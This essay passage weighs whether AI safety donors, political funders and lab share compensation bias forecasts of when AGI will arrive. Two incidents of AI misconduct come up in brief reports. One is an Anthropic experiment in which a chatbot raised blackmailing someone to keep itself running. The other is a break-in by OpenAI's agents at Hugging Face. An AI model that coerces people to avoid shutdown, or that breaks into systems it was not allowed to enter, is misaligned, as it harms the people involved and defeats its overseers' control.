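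Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, also used its money to commission forecasts from a different group. Those forecasts badly underestimated progress too, as did some very good AI forecasters he consulted as a check. It is simpler to suppose that nearly everyone underestimated AI than that they were all trying to please the same funder.

Yudkowsky conceded that he should update somewhat towards thinking that the superforecasters had reported honestly and simply knew even less about AI than Open Philanthropy did. He also agreed with Cotton-Barratt that the organisation's staff had been earnest, but he did not withdraw his main charge. He thought they had never realised how hard it is to keep what pleases one's "funders and friends" from influencing one's beliefs about timelines, and so had ended up with absurd and self-serving beliefs.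 On this view, Open Philanthropy's staff were under the same pressure as their grantees, because they too depended on a donor and wanted academics to respect them.

### Has the pressure reversed?

Coefficient Giving now cites short timelines as a reason for urgency, so an applicant trying to please the same funder today would guess differently. Yudkowsky himself has said that people can now lose a lot of credit for a median AGI date more than thirty years away. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 would have been close to the official estimate in 2020 but might feel a need to justify that view in 2026.

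This could needlessly discourage good candidates. A person who expects AGI in 2050 could do excellent work on a team that plans for 2029, because the job is to work out what would help if AGI came early. But they may not trust an interviewer to see it that way, and may keep quiet about their forecast or not apply.

If grantees' timelines are getting shorter, that doesn't show the funder is responsible, because grantees and grantmakers have watched the same AI progress and it could have persuaded them separately. Better evidence would come from researchers on grants who continue to publish long timelines, and from what happens to their funding.

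Epoch is the most encouraging case. In 2025 Ege Erdil, then one of its researchers, argued in its newsletter for timelines of several decades. Coefficient Giving has since given Epoch a much larger grant, so Epoch evidently kept its main supporter after publishing that view. But Erdil and Barnett, who had also worked there, left in 2025 to start a company, and the new grant doesn't pay their salaries. Knowing whether a current employee could comfortably make the same argument would be more informative.

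A funder also has good reasons to want the truth from an organisation like Epoch. In Cook's model, described earlier, a funder that confidently plans around the wrong date can lose a large part of its impact, so paying for data that flatters its views would be a mistake. But Epoch has an interest in AI remaining important enough to track, and so does METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. If progress stopped for ten years, both would probably shrink. That gives them some reason to choose measures on which AI is improving quickly, even if every number they publish is accurate.

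Results from forecasting platforms have also differed from their funder's view, in both directions. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* lists Metaculus among the platforms Open Philanthropy has funded. In 2023, Lawsen used the Metaculus users' median date for AGI, July 2027, which was decades earlier than the dates Cotra and Karnofsky had published for transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the superforecasters' tournament, still found a median of 2050 among experts in 2026, after Coefficient Giving had moved to shorter timelines. However, Metaculus and the institute mostly collect other people's forecasts, so their results depend on who takes part. One commenter thought Metaculus attracts a disproportionate number of people who already worry about AI. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether salaried researchers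 feel free to disagree with the people who pay them.

The AI Futures Project also depends on donations, and it publishes its own researchers' forecasts, which depend much more on judgement than METR's measurements do. But Kokotajlo reached his median of about 2030 when the best-known estimate from the field's largest funder was 2050, so he can't have copied it from a funder that adopted short timelines later. However, if donors now prefer groups that expect AGI soon, his group will grow more easily than one whose founder used the same spreadsheet and got 2050.

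## Does AI safety funding keep exaggerated claims of imminent AGI alive?

A donor who prefers early AGI dates can help the groups that publish them grow, even if everyone is sincere. Some critics make the harsher accusation that money keeps people claiming AGI is imminent when the evidence doesn't support it. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, said this from inside the field in 2019. Journalists and then Trump administration officials later made a political version of the accusation, which blames a few rich donors for public fear of AI.

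### Why Taylor called short timelines a scam

Taylor first argued that a project leader who wants a lot of money has to claim that the project is worth that much, and that an AI project is usually worth more if AI is coming soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union but never simulated a human brain.

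How much an applicant gains by exaggerating depends on how the donor decides. Suppose a project costs $2 million and would be worth $20 million if AGI arrived within ten years, but nothing otherwise. A donor should fund it if the chance of AGI in that time is above 10%. An applicant who privately thinks the chance is 5% has a strong reason to exaggerate, but one who thinks it is 15% gains nothing by claiming 50% unless a higher chance also brings a larger grant. Karnofsky used a similar threshold in 2016 when he explained why Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority, so applicants to the field's main funder didn't need to promise AGI soon, as long as they didn't rule it out.

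Fear of a rival can also raise money. Taylor compared talk of an AI race to the "missile gap", the US Air Force's false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons. Taylor heard the same reasoning from people who said they had to build AGI first because nobody else would make it safe. AI had a similar scare after 1982, when Japan began Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a ten-year project to build intelligent machines. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department started its own large programme. The Japanese project fell far short of its goals, and by 1992 some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more government support.

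She also described an unnamed AI organisation that was telling people that AGI would probably come within twenty years, that many of its reasons were secret, and that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it. If an organisation would say this whether or not it had good reasons, hearing it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. But some arguments really might speed up AGI, and as a compromise, a commenter suggested that researchers publish their probabilities and say how much of their confidence came from arguments they wouldn't share.

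Taylor's last complaint was about how the field treated critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time wouldn't lead to AGI, AI researchers at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. When Gary Marcus criticised deep learning in 2018, researchers told him to propose his own solution, or to make his case in conference papers instead of magazines. Taylor argued that if critics may speak only when they have an alternative, each acceptable criticism becomes another story about how AGI might come soon.

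Taylor didn't deny that deep learning was a major advance, and she wasn't certain that AGI would take more than twenty years. She thought people mostly hid the deception from themselves, as in motivated reasoning, rather than consciously lying. She also acknowledged that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing.

Taylor left the technical case against short timelines to Marcus, so her essay can persuade only readers who already doubt the arguments for them. Her historical examples show governments paying people to build AI, which is weak evidence that donors pay safety researchers to predict it. Her evidence about critics is weaker still. Zachary Lipton, a researcher who had criticised Marcus, replied that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about near-term AGI. Taylor added a note conceding that some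 of the people she had quoted were arguing against short timelines. She maintained that their rules for criticism still favoured short timelines, but it's hard to see how rules that silence people on both sides would do that.

Secrecy is also less of a problem now than it was in 2019. Anyone can put new inputs into the AI Futures Project's model or check the tasks behind a published measurement. But AI companies still know things about their unreleased systems that outsiders can't verify.

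### The case for bias the other way

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected in the comments that Taylor had looked for bias on only one side. He compared her essay to one calling the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertising lead people to support it. Such an essay would be useless without examining whether the same influences help the Republicans. He argued that Taylor's essay shouldn't change anyone's mind if someone could write an equally convincing one about bias towards long timelines.

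Alexander accepted that businesses were probably too optimistic about AI, but most people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. He also disliked calling something a "scam" or a "lie" when it might be an honest report of biased reasoning. To find out which bias was stronger, he suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating.

Taylor agreed that pressure to hold mainstream views could push people towards medium or long timelines, but said she couldn't have written an equally strong essay about that bias without lying. She added that courts let one side present its case without requiring it to present the other side's.

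The comparison with a court works only if somebody presents the other case, and another commenter did. Many AI researchers in 2019 associated short timelines with hype and thought long ones more scientific. Some had lived through the "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after researchers promised too much, and they feared another. The commenter listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, among those who had publicly said AGI was far away. A researcher could therefore protect the field's funding by predicting a late date.

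Alexander seems to have had the stronger argument. Taylor identified a real pressure, but she didn't show that it was stronger than the pressure against it. Six years later, one commenter returned to admit that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact and that the boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that AI was underrated. A 2019 forecast of AGI within twenty years has until 2039 to come true. But even if funding inflated people's expectations in 2019, the progress that followed exceeded them.

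### What the political totals count

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, published the first figure widely used to support the political accusation. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had given half a billion dollars since 2014 to work on existential risk from AI. Most came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund. She relied on published lists of grants and left out funding for work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

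The total later passed $1 billion, partly because Weiss-Blatt counted more kinds of money. In a post on X that *Test Information Space* reproduces, she explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Adding its money raises the totals to about $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion, of which FLI accounts for 57% and 43% respectively.

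A much smaller sum caused more alarm in Washington. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. The three senators helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and, that spring, $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation, $10 million of it for biosecurity.

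Critics told Bordelon that the fellows would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. They also worried that the network would promote licences that only the largest AI companies could easily obtain. Open Philanthropy had links to some of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

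Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its policy grantees didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. He rejected the idea that anyone was doing this for money. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden large companies most, though many experts disagreed.

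Horizon's director said the institute didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it also valued ideological diversity. Even without screening, a fellowship with this origin would probably attract more people who already worried about AI.

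Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is open about wanting to shape the government's expertise. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that philanthropy should build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it had funded.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks's evidence included a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. Open Philanthropy answered that AI could bring enormous benefits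 but also posed unprecedented risks, and said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. This is the best short answer to Sacks, because if donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, Americans should have distrusted it for the donors' reasons. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, also found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

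Public opinion on AI changed a lot in the autumn of 2026. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor's findings that 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival and that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Mowshowitz attributes the change to two events, the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Donors had paid some of the people who explained these events to the public, but the donors didn't cause the events.

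### The accusation in late 2026

The claimed totals have grown faster than the spending on AI safety. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claims in *The $43 Billion Machine* that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The group's press release describes the money already spent as support for Democrats and left-wing causes. Weiss-Blatt's totals for AI existential risk equal only 20–26% of $5.9 billion, so most of the money probably went to other things, such as Coefficient Giving's grants for global health.

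The group also reports $611 million in political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats. A New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* includes donations to AI safety organisations such as FLI in that figure. If that's correct, some of it isn't campaign money. The blogger who quotes the article points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address with, and has financial connections to, an institute run by Trump's former chief of staff.

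Meanwhile, officials have attacked effective altruism in general. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes a September post promising that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country", from an X account linked to the Department of War. A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026). In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics of the administration say these attacks distract from growing public concern about AI.

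Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Khaleej Times that people sometimes misinterpret the movement because its ideas are "just strange enough". Nadav Brandes, a geneticist attending one of the movement's conferences, defended its AI work by saying that nobody would take the issue very seriously today without its pioneers. He meant this as praise, but it supports part of the critics' argument, because the money probably did make AI risk a respectable subject sooner. Tracing grants can't show whether the donors spread a false belief or drew attention to a real problem, since that depends on whether the risk is real.

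### Dangerous is not the same as near

Nearly all of these totals measure spending on the idea that AI is dangerous, which someone can believe while still expecting AGI in 2070. In 2023, critics of Open Philanthropy's fellows complained that the fellows would make Congress worry about distant threats, which is almost the opposite of saying that AGI is imminent. When Open Philanthropy gave most of the money in Weiss-Blatt's first total, it was better known for long timelines, as the dispute over the Biological Anchors report showed. If its funding favored a particular timeline in those years, it was probably a long one.

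Sacks did complain about timing, but he was criticizing a company, Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said in May 2025 that losing control of AI and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but that people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. His examples came from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and included a prediction that half of white-collar jobs would soon disappear. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both major AI safety donors, were early investors in Anthropic. But Amodei doesn't depend on philanthropic grants, and he would have reasons to make such predictions even if AI safety charities didn't exist.

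Weiss-Blatt's own research suggests that the belief that AI was dangerous came before the money, so the money didn't create it. Her Techdirt piece *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* collects forum posts by leading effective altruists from 2011 onwards to show that they cared more about existential risk than they told the public. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that if you take the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing it matters far more than reducing global poverty. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016.

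The posts do show people choosing their public statements for effect. In 2015 Alexander, the blogger who later answered Taylor, wrote that supporters of AI risk charities "should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". But these people were playing down their concern about AI because it put off recruits and donors. Jonas Vollmer, who ran a fundraising organisation, said in 2018 that his group prioritised the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities. Someone seeking donations from the general public in those years would have done better to talk about poverty than about AI.

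Short timelines also existed before large donors favoured them, as the 2017 Oxford medians and Kokotajlo's early forecast of 2030 show. Donors were already funding some of these forecasters and could still have influenced them, but the forecasters are unlikely to have got their dates from a funder that publicly expected AGI around 2050.

A more recent comparison also goes against the accusation. In December 2025, an effective altruist critic of short timelines noted in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* that the Metaculus forecast date for AGI had moved from 2030 to 2033 that year. The *AI 2027* forecasters had also moved their date later. Over the same period, Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety roughly doubled. If funding strongly pushed forecasts towards early dates, it would be surprising for them to move later that year. But one year is a short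 test, and forecasters were also reacting to many other things.

People funded by AI safety donors do expect AGI earlier than most experts, but later than at least one company leader. In February 2026 a survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk found a median year for AGI of 2033. That is 17 years earlier than the median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey that spring, though that survey set a demanding test for AGI. It is four or five years later than the date Hassabis gives.

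### Money for research, publicity and forecasts

For most of the past decade, AI safety donors spent little on publicity, though they would presumably have spent a lot if they had wanted to frighten the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading elite institutions and training people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Muehlhauser has written that public argument is a small part of the work needed and that most concrete progress has come from people working behind the scenes. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has complained that many effective altruist institutions don't want to fund public advocacy for one.

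This has begun to change. FLI has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced video makers on condition that 60% of what they made during it was about AI's effects on society. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid someone else to make got 1.6 million.

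Money for journalism is harder to classify. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that Tarbell's donors included Open Philanthropy and FLI. Even if the reporters are independent, they could still shift coverage, because a newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will publish more stories about AI.

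Publicity does reward exaggeration, but the reward comes from viewers as much as from donors. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to keep itself running. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Someone with no funding would have the same reason to change the title.

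To find out whether money sustains claims about AGI dates in particular, we would need to know how much goes to organisations that publish them, and none of the headline totals gives this separately. Epoch AI is one of the larger examples. Its *Funders* page lists grants from Coefficient Giving worth about $34.6 million since March 2025. The latest, $22.7 million in October 2026, is about a third of the three-year, $68 million grant described earlier. Even the full $68 million would be less than 7% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year, and much of Epoch's work has little to do with AGI dates. For example, one of its smaller grants, for $2.7 million, pays for a public tracker of data centres.

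A small share of the money could still have a large influence, because thousands of people can repeat a forecast that a few people wrote. But the groups receiving it don't agree with each other. Epoch has published arguments for timelines of several decades, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, so a donor who wanted claims of imminent AGI couldn't rely on these groups to make them.

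### What companies and investors gain

AI companies have a much larger financial interest in early AGI than charities do. According to CTech, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion when it had no product and no profit. They were paying for the prospect of superintelligence. That valuation is more than 27 times Weiss-Blatt's $1.17 billion total. Although a valuation is not money spent, it shows how much some investors stand to lose if people stop believing in the technology.

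Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that companies also benefit from talk of danger. Tobacco companies called for more research to cast doubt on scientific evidence that threatened their products. He thinks AI companies instead avoid regulation by filling public debate with possible future risks. On this account, the safety charities are useful to the industry, whether or not they intend to be.

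Mowshowitz disagrees. He points out that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by refusing permission, so people who want to talk about it often resign first. A company that used extinction as marketing would be unlikely to discourage its employees from discussing it.

His reply is convincing about danger but doesn't address when AGI will arrive. A company can discourage its staff from discussing extinction while telling investors that AGI is three years away, a claim that helps it raise money. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Transformer described a similar asymmetry in how the company vetted papers. Companies therefore have a clear incentive to predict that AGI will arrive soon, but mixed incentives to talk about danger. Such talk might help them obtain favourable rules, but it also frightens customers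 and could lead governments to stop them.

Safety groups may depend on AI companies in a different way. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates weren't raising the alarm to help the companies, but that many advocates risked being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. This would be a serious bias, but it would affect advocates' policy positions more than their AGI timelines.

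### The industry's political spending

Companies and investors are also spending heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, has raised $140 million for the 2026 midterm elections, according to Common Dreams. Its contributors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Brockman has since backed out of giving a second $25 million, as Shapira discusses in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Public First, which supports candidates who want more safeguards, was aiming to raise at least $50 million, and Anthropic gave it $20 million.

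By these figures, Leading the Future has raised nearly three times what Public First set out to raise. Weiss-Blatt's first total implies that effective altruist funders gave about $100 million to all work on AI existential risk in an average two-year period, and Leading the Future has raised more than that for one election. The Bull Moose Project's $611 million would reverse the comparison, but that figure appears to cover the donors' political giving on every subject.

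Leading the Future's campaign doesn't depend on AGI being close. Build American AI, an advocacy group connected to Leading the Future, announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. Its marketing agency has offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a Wired report quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. This messaging is the closest recent parallel to the missile gap in Taylor's essay, and opponents of AI safety advocates are paying for it. *The Proxy Battle* also notes that both sides treat Chinese AI as a threat, so neither has much reason to question the idea of a race.

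### What would happen after a market crash

The critic who pointed out that timelines had lengthened in 2025 also argued that there is very probably an AI bubble, that its collapse would be far larger than that of FTX, and that the collapse might damage the credibility of the story that AGI is imminent. But the critic didn't expect funding to disappear, and feared that effective altruists would keep the story going by postponing the date, as Elon Musk has done for years with self-driving cars, or by reinterpreting what they had predicted.

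A crash wouldn't be a clear test of whether AGI is near, as the critic's own argument shows. The critic wrote in the comments that analysts hardly mention AGI when they value AI companies, and that even the optimists expect ordinary improvements in office software and customer service. If so, a crash would mean that these products had disappointed investors or that investors had paid too much. The critic answered this with an analogy to chess. A computer that plays chess well isn't strong evidence that AGI is near, but if computers couldn't play at all, that would be strong evidence that it isn't. Similarly, if AI failed even at office work, AGI would look much further away.

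Events since then have weakened the essay's premise that generative AI could do little of practical or financial value for businesses. Todd's review of recent forecasts, including those of revenue and use at work, found that most people had underestimated progress. Markets could still crash, since people can pay too much for shares in a technology that works.

Several commenters defended the funding without arguing that AGI would arrive soon. The critic had cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. One commenter replied that "unlikely" could still mean a chance above 10%, which would justify the field's few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year. Another objected to this argument because the money could instead go toward reducing the risk of nuclear war, and because some AI safety proposals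 might do harm. A third pointed out that AI safety groups recommend policies that contradict each other, so a 10% chance of AGI can't justify all of them.

If the 10% argument is right, donors could lose confidence that AGI will arrive by 2030 and still have good reason to give, so continued funding after a crash wouldn't show that they were protecting a discredited claim. It would be more suspicious if they kept paying the same forecasters for confident new dates after the old ones had passed, without asking what went wrong.

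The critic is probably right that the existing money would survive a crash. Much of it comes from Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook. But a crash could stop the expected wave of new donors, which TNW reports depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

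## Does pay in company shares give AI lab staff a stake in near-term AGI?

AI companies pay their staff, including their safety teams, partly in shares. These people may find near-term AGI easier to believe in if the belief makes them richer, which depends on what moves the share price and when they can sell.

### How employees turn shares into money

AI companies mostly grant shares as options or restricted stock units. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met. Both usually vest, meaning the employee comes to own the grant gradually. Most of Anthropic's units vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, and their vesting also depended on the company listing on the stock market.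 If a $4 million grant vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after one year keeps $1 million and gives up $3 million.

New options are riskier than units. If a share price of $83 halves, a unit loses half its value, while an option to buy at $83 is no longer worth using. Older options with a very low purchase price behave almost like shares. Anthropic granted options in 2024 at an average purchase price of $1.30, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, and those would lose about 51% of their value if the share price halved from $83.

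Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so companies sometimes arrange a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees. Anthropic did this earlier in 2026. The company decides when to hold a tender offer and may decide who can take part. Employees' wealth can therefore depend on staying on good terms with the company, even after they leave.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Existing shareholders usually have to wait before selling after a listing, under an agreement called a lock-up. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders and the largest holders. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports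 its 2026 results.

After that, most employees will need a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and that Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. The wait will prevent them from selling immediately in response to favorable news about AGI.

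### How much the staff hold

OpenAI's stock pay was projected to average about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that this is about 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public, which implies that those companies paid around $44,000 per employee. OpenAI's stock pay was also projected to equal 46% of its revenue, compared with about 6% at the other companies.

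Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion of stock pay in 2025. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and the growth rate in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* implies it had roughly 1,960 by September 2025. If it averaged 1,600 employees over the year, stock pay came to about $750,000 per employee, half of OpenAI's figure. The true amount was higher, because Anthropic hadn't yet started to count its restricted stock units as an expense.

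Pay figures also leave out what happens to the shares after they are granted. At $83 a share, the shares behind Anthropic's outstanding options and units were worth $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. Few employees hold close to that much. Early employees hold far more than recent ones, former employees may hold some of the total, and some may never vest.

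Estimates of how many Anthropic staff are millionaires vary. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. The research firm Sacra counted only vested shares and estimated about 2,800 current and former employees. Reuters couldn't verify either firm's model.

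Anthropic's filing doesn't show how shares are divided among its staff, so there is no separate figure for safety teams. The closest estimate is from an investor at Menlo Ventures, who told Fortune that research scientists at a startup in its fourth major funding round can get grants of $2 million to $4 million. A safety researcher at the same level would probably get a similar amount. Joining date may matter more than role, since a 2024 Anthropic advertisement for an administrative job also described equity as "a major component" of the pay. Safety nonprofits have no shares to offer, though they can raise salaries.

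### What makes the shares more valuable

A $4 million grant of shares made when the company is worth $1 trillion loses $2 million in value if the valuation halves. The valuation can change because AGI arrives, because investors change their minds about whether it will, or because the company's ordinary business does better or worse than they expected.

Suppose investors think the company's ordinary business is worth $700 billion, and see a 10% chance that AGI will arrive and make the company worth $3.7 trillion instead. They would then value the company at 0.9 × $700 billion + 0.1 × $3.7 trillion = $1 trillion.

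| What happens | Value of the company | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Investors raise the chance of AGI to 20% | $1.3 trillion | $5.2 million |
| Investors stop expecting AGI at all | $0.7 trillion | $2.8 million |
| The ordinary business becomes worth 30% more | $1.19 trillion | $4.8 million |
| AGI arrives and shareholders profit | $3.7 trillion | $14.8 million |
| AGI arrives and shareholders get nothing | 0 | 0 |

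The largest gain comes from AGI itself, but employees can collect it only if they still hold their shares, the company beats its rivals, governments let shareholders keep the profits, and people stay in control of the technology. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

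On the numbers in the table, an employee who could sell shares for $4 million today should wait for AGI only if the chance of shareholders profiting from it is above 27%. If AI makes goods so plentiful and cheap that a dollar is only half as useful afterwards, the chance has to be above 54%. An employee who doesn't want to take that risk can sell first. Anthropic's lock-up ends for most holders by mid-May 2027, before the 2028 or 2029 date Hassabis gives for AGI. For someone who plans to sell by then, the price depends on revenue and investors' expectations, not on whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2059.

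Opinion alone can move the price of Anthropic's shares a long way. They sold for $83 on a Wednesday evening and opened at $111.50 the next day, though AGI had come no closer overnight. That 34% rise would have turned a $4 million holding into about $5.4 million. Ordinary business results also affect the company's value. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's expected value on prediction markets fell by about 4% after news that its revenue had grown "only" 45% in three months.

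In practice, revenue growth is hard to separate from expectations of AGI, because an investor who looks only at sales forecasts can still be betting on something like AGI. Anthropic's prospectus implies that its potential market is worth about $40 trillion, an estimate of what all the world's knowledge workers produced in 2025. An AI system that could do most of that work would nearly meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is for AI to improve itself, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without this.

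Expecting AGI soon also makes unvested shares worth less to an employee. This calculation assumes, like the earlier one for doctorates, that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, and that shares are useless once it does. A grant that vests evenly over four years is then worth 87% of its face value to an employee whose median date for AGI is ten years away, but only 54% to one whose median is two years away. A selfish employee would want investors to expect AGI soon, but would want it to arrive later than they expect.

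So the shares give employees a financial reason to say that AGI is near, but hardly any reason to believe it. Even the reason to say it is weak for most of them, because one researcher can do little to change the share price. If a researcher's essay raised the company's value by a thousandth of a percent, a $4 million share grant would gain $40. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a much larger audience, and Fortune put his wealth at $15.5 billion in August. If most of that is in Anthropic shares, the same rise would add about $155,000.

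People can also believe AGI is near without owning shares in their lab. Sam Altman owns no shares in OpenAI and has been one of the most prominent people predicting AGI soon, although he has other investments and runs a company that needs to raise money. Google pays its DeepMind staff in shares of Alphabet, whose value depends heavily on advertising, so their pay is less sensitive to opinions about AGI than OpenAI staff's pay is. Hassabis still expects AGI within about three years.

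### Who joins, who stays and what they find comfortable to think

Share pay can still affect opinion inside a company by affecting who works there. Suppose two equally good safety researchers each get an offer that includes a $4 million share grant. One expects the share price to double, so she values the grant at $8 million. The other thinks AI shares are a bubble and expects the price to halve, so he values it at $2 million. The optimist is more likely to accept. After a few hundred such offers, the company will be full of people who expected AI to make a lot of money before they had any stake in it.

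Anthropic's leaders seem worried about attracting people who mostly want the money. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that interviewers there have asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy. But some candidates pay more than $4,000 for coaching before applying, and a good coach could supply a better answer, so the question tests whether people know what Anthropic wants to hear as much as whether they care about safety.

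Vesting then gives people a reason to stay, and a rising share price strengthens it. Someone with $3 million still to vest has $12 million at stake if the price quadruples, and may stay even after losing faith in the company. Hill's chief executive told CNN that very few employees have left Anthropic, and that they understand what they could lose. But low turnover isn't strong evidence that unvested shares keep people from leaving. The workforce grew by about 170% in a year, so at least 63% of employees had been there for less than twelve months, and few people leave any job that quickly.

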